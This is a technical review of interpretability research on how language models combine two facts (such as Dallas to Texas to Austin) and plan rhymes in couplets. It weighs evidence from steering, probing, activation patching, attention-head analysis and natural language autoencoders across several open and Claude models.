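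The researchers suspect that training for factual accuracy makes commercial models less likely to accept false premises. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) notes that larger models often rely on stored knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. A failure on the Dallas version would therefore be hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) also gives models false facts to combine, but lets them write out their reasoning. The version with state capitals and an immediate answer is still a proposal.

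### Following the model's own mistakes

Models also already get some facts wrong. Suppose a model consistently places a small Kansas town in Nebraska. When asked for the capital of the state containing that town, it should answer "Lincoln" if it combines facts, or "Topeka" if it has memorized a link between the town and its real state capital.

The model's wrong answers are informative in this test, so it would keep only the questions where the model gets a single fact wrong, which the usual filters remove. It needs no fine-tuning or false premise, so it tests the model as it is.

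To run it, a tester would ask for the states of several thousand small towns in different phrasings and keep the towns that the model always puts in the same wrong state. The tester would then ask for the capital of the state each town is in and require an immediate answer. If the model named the wrong state's capital for 28 of 40 such towns and the correct capital for 4, its mistakes about the states would clearly be carrying over into its answers about the capitals.

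Some of these answers could still come from a shortcut. If Nebraska has a town with the same name, the training data may mention that town and Lincoln together. The tester should exclude towns that share a name with one in the wrong state, and towns that appear in the same documents as the wrong capital. Even then, a model might loosely associate a town with Nebraska and everything in it, including Lincoln. The tester could gauge this effect by checking how often the model names Omaha, which is larger than Lincoln but isn't the capital.

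The closest published work seems to be *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether a model's answer stays the same when its own answer to the first step replaces that step in the question. For example, a model that names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best movie of 2022 should give the same running time for "the best movie of 2022" as for that title. Versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 were often inconsistent on the paper's tasks.

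Their measure also includes cases where the model gets the first step right. A model that memorized the final answer would be consistent in those cases too, so only mistakes on the first step can distinguish the two mechanisms. The proposed test can't be applied to Dallas, however, because Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably knows which state Dallas is in. The towns it gets wrong will mostly be obscure ones.

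### What a positive result would establish

If a model's answers follow randomly assigned towns, they depend causally on the fact linking each town to its state. This is good evidence for claim (a), that the model combines two facts. The error-following test gives slightly weaker evidence, because the tester doesn't choose the mistakes and something else might cause both wrong answers.

Claim (b), that the answer passes through a representation of Texas, would become more plausible but wouldn't follow. States and capitals match one to one, so a model might go from Velmora to something like "places governed from Columbus" without representing Ohio. The tester could also ask for the state's largest city, its postal abbreviation and its governor. If learning one sentence about Velmora changed all of these answers correctly, a natural explanation would be that they share a representation of Ohio.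 Locating that representation, or altering it to change the answer, would still require access to the activations.

The model's answers also don't show when it combined the facts. It might look up Ohio and then Columbus each time it is asked. Or, while learning that Velmora is in Ohio, it might have strengthened a direct link from Velmora to Columbus, so that it no longer needs Ohio to answer. It would pass the test either way. A false premise in the prompt removes this ambiguity, because the model can't have combined the facts before reading the premise. But the premise names Texas, so the model may only have to match Dallas with a word already in the prompt, whereas the original prompt doesn't mention Texas.

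The output also can't show at which token a model retrieves the bridge. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* tested single facts by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. The fine-tuned models could retrieve a new fact while processing the entity's name or at the last token before the answer. Some facts required retrieval at both points, and for others either one was enough. A model could similarly retrieve Texas at "Dallas" or at "is" and write "Austin" either way.

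## Steering, probing and patching rhymes without circuit graphs

Finding out where a model stores information about an upcoming rhyme, or whether it represents particular rhyme words before writing them, requires access to its activations but not necessarily a transcoder or an attribution graph. Many experiments require only a model with public weights, a computer that can run it and a set of first lines to prompt it with.

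### Steering a model toward another rhyme

Maar and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to a model's activations as it runs. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they ran the model on many first lines of each kind and recorded the activations at the same point in every line. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

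v = 1.5 × (average for lines rhyming with "pain" − average for lines rhyming with "sick")

If one of the numbers averages 2 in the "sick" lines and 4 in the "pain" lines, steering adds 3 to it, which is 1.5 times the difference. Because the lines in each group cover many topics, averaging should cancel most differences other than the rhyme. A multiplier of 1 often worked too, but the researchers found that larger values worked more consistently, perhaps because the averages capture the rhyme imperfectly.

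For 20 pairs of rhyme families, they computed each average from 85 first lines and tested the vectors on 20 others. They added the vector at one token and one layer, then let the model write the second line normally. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

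In nearly all of the 23 models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. For each model and pair of rhymes, the researchers reported the layer and token where steering worked best. This selection makes the rates slightly higher than they would be on new data, but it is very unlikely to produce rates this high on its own.

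Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In one couplet, steering Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". In the regeneration test, steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

The method needs little data. With the most capable models, a few example lines were enough, and sometimes a single pair.

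### The last word and the line break

Steering worked in all 23 models at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. Steering there is close to editing the prompt. If the vector makes the model treat "brick" as a word that rhymes with "rain", even a model that improvises will produce the new rhyme, because it uses "brick" to choose its rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. The new ending therefore doesn't show that the model planned ahead, though Maar and colleagues take it as evidence of forward planning.

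An improviser wouldn't change the earlier words to suit the new rhyme, so the change in those words supports claim (a), that the model chooses them for that purpose. A tester could get similar evidence from text alone by replacing "sick" with "ill" in the prompt, but steering has the advantage of leaving the text of the first line unchanged.

Steering at the line break is more informative, because that token has no rhyming word to reinterpret. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in the middle layers. The new rhyme appeared slightly less often than with steering at the last word, but the earlier words adapted to it about as well. So these two models use rhyme information from the line break for both the ending and the words before it. This is claim (c) of the rhyme finding, but for a rhyme family instead of a particular word.

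Gemma 3 27B can use either the last word or the line break to plan a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to both, it rhymed poorly. When they blocked only one, it still planned well, but its regeneration scores were highest when it could use both. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues could redirect the carrot couplet only at the line break.

It is also uncertain what information about "-ight" at the line break represents. It could be a record of how the first line ended or preparation for how the second should end, since the two match in a couplet. An observation about Gemma 2 9B helps to distinguish them. The researchers examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activations at one layer into features. Like a transcoder, it has to be trained, but they used one from GemmaScope, a public collection. One feature was active on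 words that rhyme with "night". It was also active at the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not at the line break after the second line, where no other rhyme was due. A simple record of the last sound should appear at both line breaks, so the feature looks like preparation, at least of a sound.

Llama models seem to differ. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on words rhyming with "night" but not at line breaks, which fits with the failure of line-break steering in that model. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a study of Llama 3.2, addresses the separate question of how a model trained on text represents sound. It proposes that models have representations of how each token sounds, and points out that Lindsey and colleagues didn't examine these rigorously in Claude.

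### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens independently of one another. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry much of the rhyme information to the second line. They tested these heads by patching, or replacing some activations in one run with activations from another.

They first steered the model at the line break and recorded what the two heads produced at a later token. Then they ran the model without steering, but gave the two heads their recorded outputs. In the couplet about the brick house, the unsteered model followed "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick", and the steered model with "sun and rain". The researchers measured the model's preference for the steered continuation as a difference between two scores, taken before the model converts its scores into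 probabilities:

| Run | Preference for "sun and rain" over "every trick" |
| --- | --- |
| Unsteered | −2.6 |
| Unsteered, with the two heads patched | 4.61 |
| Steered | 5.48 |

Steering raised the preference by 8.08, and patching the two heads raised it by 7.21, or 89% as much. In the other three couplets, patching the same heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93% of steering's effect. Four couplets are a small sample, and the researchers chose them from places where steering had strongly changed the model's predictions.

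Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break, but they usually affect the choice of word only near the end of the second line. Later MLP layers then turn the heads' output into predictions of specific words. This suggests that Gemma 2 9B may store only a sound at the end of the first line and work out suitable words near the end of the second. In that case, the rhyme-family version of claim (c) would hold without claim (b), that the model represents candidate words before the second line begins.

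### Steering an answer and its article

The researchers also applied their method to questions whose answers were nouns, using pairs such as "eye" and "heart". They computed a vector from the ends of questions about each noun, then steered each model from one answer toward the other. In all 23 models, steering toward "heart" and other nouns that take "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common. The model writes the article before the noun, so steering affected an earlier word as well as the answer.

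When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering the model toward the other noun produced it much less often than a direct question would. The researchers suspect that the model spreads information about such an answer over several tokens and layers, so a change at a single point affects only part of it.

In a small experiment on verbs, Gemma 3 27B had to complete "Now there" after a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering it toward the answer "1" led it to write "is" in 93% of cases but "1" in only 58%, so in at least 35% of cases it wrote "is" without "1". The steering vector seems to have some effect on the verb that doesn't depend on the answer, so a change of verb alone isn't good evidence that the model used a planned number.

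The two rhyme heads contributed little to the answers about nouns. Planning a rhyme and planning an answer seem to use different parts of the network, at least in Gemma 2 9B.

### Reading the coming rhyme with a probe

Ma and Rui began with a method that only reads activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at one token and layer and predicts something about the text, in this case the word that will end the second line. If h stands for the activations, the probe's predictions are

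probabilities = softmax( W h + b )

where W and b contain numbers learned from examples, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe can only weigh and add the numbers it receives, so it has limited ability to work out a rhyme for itself.

The researchers collected 1,200 couplets from Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines, and had open models write new ones. They trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets and tested them on the rest. In large models, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later. In ordinary prose, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies alone.

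They also compared probes at the line break with probes at the next token, the first word of the new line. The line-break probes did better, and their advantage grew with model size. If information about the rhyme only built up as the model read more text, the later probes should have done at least as well. In Gemma 3, the advantage rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did.

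This may be evidence that large models prepare a rhyme at the line break, but the probe would also succeed if the activations there recorded only the last word of the first line. A probe trained on a thousand couplets could learn that "fright" at the end of the first line often leads to "night" at the end of the second, even if the model hadn't yet looked for a rhyme. Ma and Rui raise a similar concern, that the model may gather rhyme information at the line break by attending to the last word, but not use that information in any later computation.

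### Patching the line break

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last words, which were close in meaning, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on both versions, copied the activations at one token and layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One successful patch at the last word produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

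They patched the last word and the line break separately, using five pairs of first lines and 20 samples per pair at each layer. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Patching the last word had little effect by then, apparently because the model had already copied the rhyme information to the line break.

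Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no such handoff. Patching the last word changed their rhymes at every layer, and patching the line break had almost no effect at any of them. The researchers got the same pattern when they patched all the layers of a token at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
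| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models in the study, only Gemma 3 27B responded clearly to patches at the line break. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large. Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma 3 27B differs.

Two controls make it unlikely that the patches worked just by disrupting the model. Replacing the activations at the last word with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme. The researchers also repeated the main comparison with steering vectors and found the same pattern in the three largest models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break succeeded 85–95% of the time.

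However, the experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate in Gemma 3 27B at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts also included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment tests whether the line break affects the ending but hardly tests whether it affects the wording. Patching those opening words never changed the rhyme in any model, so the models must have taken the rhyme from the end of the first line.

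Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. (The two heads in Gemma 2 9B instead move it from the end of the first line to later words.) They ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the first line's last word. Then they changed only that word's activations, recorded the outputs of the top five heads at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced all activations at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

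Patching any single head was not enough, so a search that tested heads only individually would have missed this mechanism. The 90% figure is imprecise, since it comes from the same five pairs and its confidence interval extends past 100%.

Patching the outputs of MLP layers at the line break in Gemma 3 27B didn't change the rhyme at all. If those layers turned a sound into candidate words such as "night" and "light", and the model relied on the result, the patches should have had some effect. The model may therefore copy a sound to the line break without looking up any words there. It could also have looked up the words earlier, while processing the last word of the first line, and then copied them to the line break. Patching attention heads doesn't show whether they carry the sound or the words.

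### Readable information and used information

A probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but replacing the activations there hardly ever changed the rhyme. Ma and Rui conclude that a successful probe isn't by itself evidence of a planning site, meaning a token where changing the activations changes the coming rhyme. The same applies to any method that only reads activations, so a "rabbit" feature that is active at the line break is no better evidence than a successful probe unless changing the feature changes what the model writes.

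Patching is also limited because, when the researchers patch the line break in Llama 3.1 70B, the model can still use the original last word from one token earlier. The model may use both and follow the last word when they disagree, so the patch would fail even if the model normally uses the line break to some extent. The results show that the line break can't override the last word in these models. To test whether the models use the line break at all, it would be better to block attention to it and measure whether the rhymes get worse. Maar and colleagues did this only for Gemma 3 27B.

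A successful patch can overstate the line break's role. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information there might influence the model only when someone inserts it artificially. The blocking experiment makes this less likely for Gemma 3 27B, because the regeneration scores fell when the model couldn't attend to the line break, even though nothing had been inserted.

These experiments can also distinguish models that no text-only test could tell apart. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B both write rhyming couplets, but Llama gets the rhyme from the last word of the first line, while Gemma can get it from the line break. Llama may be recomputing the rhyme at each word, like the second of the three models that could produce the same lines. But patching at the last word works in late layers as well as early ones, so Llama may instead have prepared the rhyme while processing that word and stored it at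 that token.

### Describing activations in words

Steering and patching require the investigator to choose the alternative rhyme in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes activations without needing such a choice, and tested it on the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more recent model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the model. One takes the activations at a single token and writes a description of them. The other reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. If h is the original activations and ĥ is the reproduction, training reduces the average squared distance between them:

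loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that if another network can rebuild the activations from a description, the description must contain much of the information in them. The finished systems captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

For the carrot couplet, the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit, a likely ending with "rabbit", and the word "habit". The technical paper says these descriptions "suggest" a plan to end with "rabbit". Anthropic's post for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and presents them as showing Claude planning possible rhymes in advance.

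The cautious wording is better, because the descriptions alone are weak evidence. The network that writes them is a copy of Claude and can write verse, so it could presumably come up with "rabbit" itself even if the activations recorded only that the text was a couplet about a carrot ending in "grab it". It may also have been encouraged to guess at what comes next, because before the main training the researchers taught it to imitate summaries of what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it predicts the next words. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

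The descriptions also contain errors. One description for the couplet quotes a line about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt, and elsewhere treats "rabbit" as the word just before the line break, where the prompt has "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. They tested this only on claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about the model's plans in the same way.

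To test causation, the researchers also edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The second network converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers used the difference as a steering vector at the line break. When the vector was at least half as large as the original activations, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

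Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so this result, like the "green" injection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is hard to explain as a rhyme chosen at the end of the line. But the steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also note that the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to mention mice. In that case, the changed output wouldn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 plans "rabbit" when it isn't steered.

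In a stricter version of the test, they entirely replaced the activations at the line break with ones reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse", provided they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning mechanism.

The second result is more relevant to the original finding, because it comes from the same model and the intervention doesn't use a transcoder. It confirms that the content of the line break can determine the ending. But the result isn't fully independent, since the researchers used the earlier circuit tracing to choose the layer. They could have found that layer by trying ordinary patching at each one, as Ma and Rui did.

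### What the cheaper methods can establish

Ma and Rui's patching needed no training and used only five pairs of lines for each token and layer. Computing their steering vectors took 1,000 runs of each model, and testing them took more. Both methods need much less compute than training a cross-layer transcoder. Natural language autoencoders don't need a transcoder, but they still take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the finished system generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation.

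Steering provides good evidence for claim (a), although text-only tests could too. For claim (c), steering, probing and patching can identify the line break as the location and show that changing the activations there changes the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also showed that, in the two Gemma models, the words leading up to the rhyme change with it. Anthropic could have tested both parts of claim (c) on Claude 3.5 Haiku using pairs of first lines, without a transcoder.

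Claim (b) is harder, because most of these experiments change a whole rhyme family. Maar and colleagues tried to steer toward a particular word. They collected first lines that led the model to end the second line with "night" at least 80% of the time, and others that did the same for "light". They then computed a vector between the two sets at the line break and applied it after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which rhymes with both words. In 500 samples, it changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

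The two words rhyme, so sound can't explain this effect, but the subject of the lines might. First lines that lead to "night" are probably often about darkness, and the vector may have carried that theme. Only a handful of lines passed the 80% filter, too few for such differences to cancel out. Counting words such as "dark" and "moon" earlier in the steered lines would be one way to check. If steering toward "night" also made those words more common, it probably changed the topic. A planned word would be the better explanation if steering affected only the last word.

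Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models, perhaps including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen, using transcoders on Qwen3, also found that planning gets stronger with model size. But the weak effect might equally come from the method, since averaging over a few lines is a crude way to isolate one word.

Probes and steering vectors also require the investigator to choose which words to test. Someone who had thought of "rabbit" and "habit" could look for each of them at the line break, but would miss any candidate they hadn't thought of. A natural language autoencoder can produce a candidate without being given a list, though it may also produce words that were not among the model's candidates. With the transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" and "habit" without specifying either word in advance, and could then test both.

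## Looking for the bridge entity inside models

Researchers looked for bridge entities in models' activations more than a year before Anthropic traced the Dallas prompt. They mostly used open models and simpler methods than attribution graphs. Their results bear on whether a model that answers "Austin" represents Texas as an intermediate step, and if so, where, which benchmark scores don't show.

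### Does the model recall the bridge entity?

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They examined each hop separately.

For the first hop, they measured how strongly the activations pointed to the bridge entity. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they took the activations at the end of the song title and converted them directly into token probabilities, skipping any remaining layers. This is called the logit lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes it as asking which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. The recall score is the log of the probability given to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

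recall at layer l = log P("Stevie"), read from the activations at layer l

The researchers then changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder, and checked whether his score was higher with the original wording. In one version they replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller". In the other version they kept the title and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second comparison is stricter because a simple association between the song and its singer would raise the score equally in both prompts.

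For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made the model's answer more consistent with what it says about his mother when the prompt names him. If p₂ is the model's distribution over next tokens for the two-hop prompt and p₁ is the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", then

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions are more alike. The researchers calculated whether consistency would rise if they nudged the activations in the direction that increases recall fastest.

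The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall is higher than with a different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| More recall makes the answer more consistent | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and increases with model size, while the evidence for the second is moderate and does not increase with size. In the 7B model, both hops passed for up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rates were much higher for some types of prompt, including one that asks for the president of a country identified by its anthem. For this type, in all three models, the first hop passed in at least 92% of cases when the researchers changed the anthem, and the second hop passed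 in at least 82%.

Anyone who could read token probabilities could have measured part of the first-hop result without access to activations. The 7B model's 71% came from its last layer, where the recall score is the log probability that "Stevie" comes next after the song title. The second-hop test required access to the activations, because the researchers had to calculate the effect of changing them.

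That test measures only the direction of the effect, so a tiny increase in consistency counts as much as a large one. The bridge entity didn't necessarily determine the answer in the roughly 60% of prompts that passed. But the researchers may also have missed some two-hop reasoning, because they changed one layer at a time and scored only the first token of each name.

### Where the bridge and the answer appear

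Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined the order of the two steps. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer when the prompt left out the song title or the relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". The Dallas equivalent would be "The capital of Dallas is", and the question would be removed if a model answered "Austin".

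They used Patchscopes, a method that can recover a whole name from activations. They copied the activations at one token and layer into a second prompt, in place of an "x" at the end of a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted him as represented in the copied activations.

The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the end of the song title and for the answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer where each first appeared. In the "wrong" cases, the model had learned both facts but failed to combine them.

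| Model | Layers | Bridge, right cases | Bridge, wrong cases | Answer, right cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared on average in an earlier layer than the answer. Information from the title seemed to reach the last token mostly in the middle layers, between those two points. In one test of this, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the end of the title and checked whether the answer changed. But this would also block a direct association between the title and Yoko Ono, so this test alone doesn't show that the model was moving "John Lennon" to the last token.

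Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge at the title in only 46–75% of cases. It may have missed some bridges, or the models may have reached the answer another way. Even when Patchscopes does find a name, the model might not use it to answer. Hanna and Ameisen make the same objection to treating readable information as evidence of planning.

The method may also place the first hop at too early a layer, because the model's remaining layers continue to process the copied activations in the second prompt. If those activations contain "performer" and "Imagine" but not yet "John Lennon", the model might work out the name during the second run.

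### Running out of layers

Real facts might have the same layer-order problem as the invented marriages and birthplaces. For example, if a model can look up John Lennon's spouse only in layers 8 to 15 but doesn't identify him until layer 18, it can't use that fact.

Biran and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the wrong answers, but their averages only partly support it. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared three layers later in the wrong cases than in the right ones. The difference was small in LLaMA 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the wrong cases.

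They tested the idea more directly with a method they call back-patching. They recorded the activations at one token in a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted those activations at the same token in an earlier layer. This gives the model another pass through the layers in between without adding outside information. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

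Those rates are generous, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and some might produce the right answer by luck. Back-patching from an unrelated question, with the same number of attempts, would show how often this happens. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't yet practical for answering questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

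The delay may not always be in the first hop, either. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching worked at least slightly better at the last token than at the end of the title. If the only problem were that the model identified John Lennon too late, we might expect back-patching to work better at the title. The last token may need more processing even after the bridge is available. And when Balesni and colleagues trained invented facts into layers in the right order, the model still did little better than chance, so layer order can't explain every failure.

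A benchmark would count all these questions as failures to combine two known facts. Back-patching suggests that in many cases the model has the necessary information but processes it too late, which is a more specific diagnosis than an accuracy score can give.

### Countries and years again

On the SOCRATES benchmark, the best models could combine facts through an unstated country but rarely through an unstated year. Yang and colleagues also applied Patchscopes to one of the tested models, Mistral 7B v0.3, using questions where it could recall each fact separately. They looked for the bridge at the end of the phrase describing it, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". The model produced the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

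Here the internal evidence agrees with the scores and suggests that the year questions go wrong at the first hop. A model can know someone's birth year but fail to retrieve it when the question only refers to it indirectly, so it never reaches the second hop. The benchmark can't distinguish this failure from retrieving 1984 and then failing to use it.

However, this method might detect "1984" less reliably than a country's name, even if the model represents both equally well. Applying Patchscopes to questions that ask only for the birth year could test this. If it often missed years that the model then gave correctly, the difference between countries and years would partly reflect the method. The comparison also covers only one fairly small model, so it doesn't explain the results for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

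### The Dallas circuit in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, free software that draws attribution graphs for open models, and used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, they found Texas features in the graph for the Dallas prompt and California features in the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland.

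They then made the same kind of swap that Lindsey and colleagues had made in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. For a slightly reworded version of the Dallas prompt, the probabilities of the next word changed as follows:

| Next word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
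| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | Below 3.6% | 11.2% |

"Sacramento" became the most likely answer, which supports claim (b), that the answer passes through a representation of the state. "San" is presumably the start of San Francisco or another Californian city. Its presence suggests that the California features also made Californian place names more likely in general, so some of the increase for "Sacramento" may not have come from looking up a capital.

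"Austin" was still the third most likely word. This could be due to a direct route from Dallas or to information about Texas that the transcoder didn't capture. The paper describes only the chain through Texas, so it doesn't provide a second example of the parallel route in claim (c).

Outsiders can run similar experiments on Neuronpedia, a website for examining models' features. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes steering the Dallas graph there. When he suppressed the Texas features, the model output "Albany", the capital of New York. When he suppressed the "capital" features, it output "Texas". Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin calls the two suppression results strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

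"Albany" is informative because no one injected New York features. The model was apparently still computing a state capital after losing the information about which state. If it also had a memorized link from Dallas to "Austin", that link was too weak to determine the answer at that steering strength. But strongly negative Texas features might also suppress "Austin" directly, which would hide a memorized link that matters when nobody intervenes.

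This repeat shows that the Texas step isn't unique to Claude and can occur in a model with only 2 billion parameters. It wasn't entirely independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen, lead authors on Anthropic's two original papers, also helped write *circuit-tracer*.

### Does the bridge always come first?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Layer-Order Inversion* that models generally work through one hop after another. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, and kept the questions where the model got both the combined question and each individual fact right.

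For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at the starting entity around layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token around layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the order reversed. The final answer appeared at the last token around layer 4.2, before the first bridge appeared at the starting entity around layer 5.6.

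They propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers picks out the one that fits. On this view, a chain such as Dallas to Texas to Austin is the most probable path through a looser process, and a shortcut occurs when the model relies directly on an answer it recalled early.

To test whether the early recall matters, they replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations near the end of the question reduced the probability of the correct answer more than replacing activations at the starting entity. The same early-layer replacement had much less effect in Llama 3 8B, the more capable model, so the early recall may be mostly a fallback for weaker models.

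The reversal has other possible explanations. A model that has learned all the single facts may also have memorized the final answer, which could easily appear before the bridges. The second prompt in Patchscopes also puts activations from layer 4 through many more layers of processing, so the model may not have computed the answer by layer 4 in the original run. Liu and colleagues filter out some spurious results from early layers, but their filters compare the generated sentences and don't remove this extra computation.

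The result does not contradict the sequential account of the Dallas question, since the researchers found no reversal with two hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also supports a sequence for two hops. It applied the logit lens to a model trained for the study and found strong signs of the bridge entity by layer 5, while the probability of the answer rose only afterwards.

There is less evidence about larger models. The largest model Biran and colleagues tested was LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, and the average gap between the bridge and the answer was under four layers. Anthropic reports that when Claude works on a multi-step math problem, the intermediate steps appear internally in the right order, but we can't infer from this whether the steps also appear in order when it combines facts about places.

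### Separating two routes on one prompt

Text-only tests can show that a model combines two facts, but finding the order and location of the steps requires access to the activations.

So does separating a direct route from the route through Texas when both lead to "Austin". None of the studies above separates the two routes for the Dallas prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues' graph is still the only evidence of a direct route there.

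An investigator could try this with steering, by averaging the activations at the names of many Texas towns, doing the same for California towns, and using the difference to steer the Dallas prompt toward California. They would then apply the same vector to prompts about obscure Texas towns that the model can place in the right state but that rarely appear alongside Austin in text.

If "Austin" kept a noticeably higher probability after "Dallas" than after the obscure towns, a direct association between Dallas and Austin would be a plausible reason. The model might also represent Dallas's location more strongly, so that the same vector has less effect. Asking for the state's governor would help distinguish these explanations. If the original answer persisted for Dallas on that question too, the vector was probably too weak, but if it persisted only for the capital, that would be good evidence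 of a direct link to Austin.

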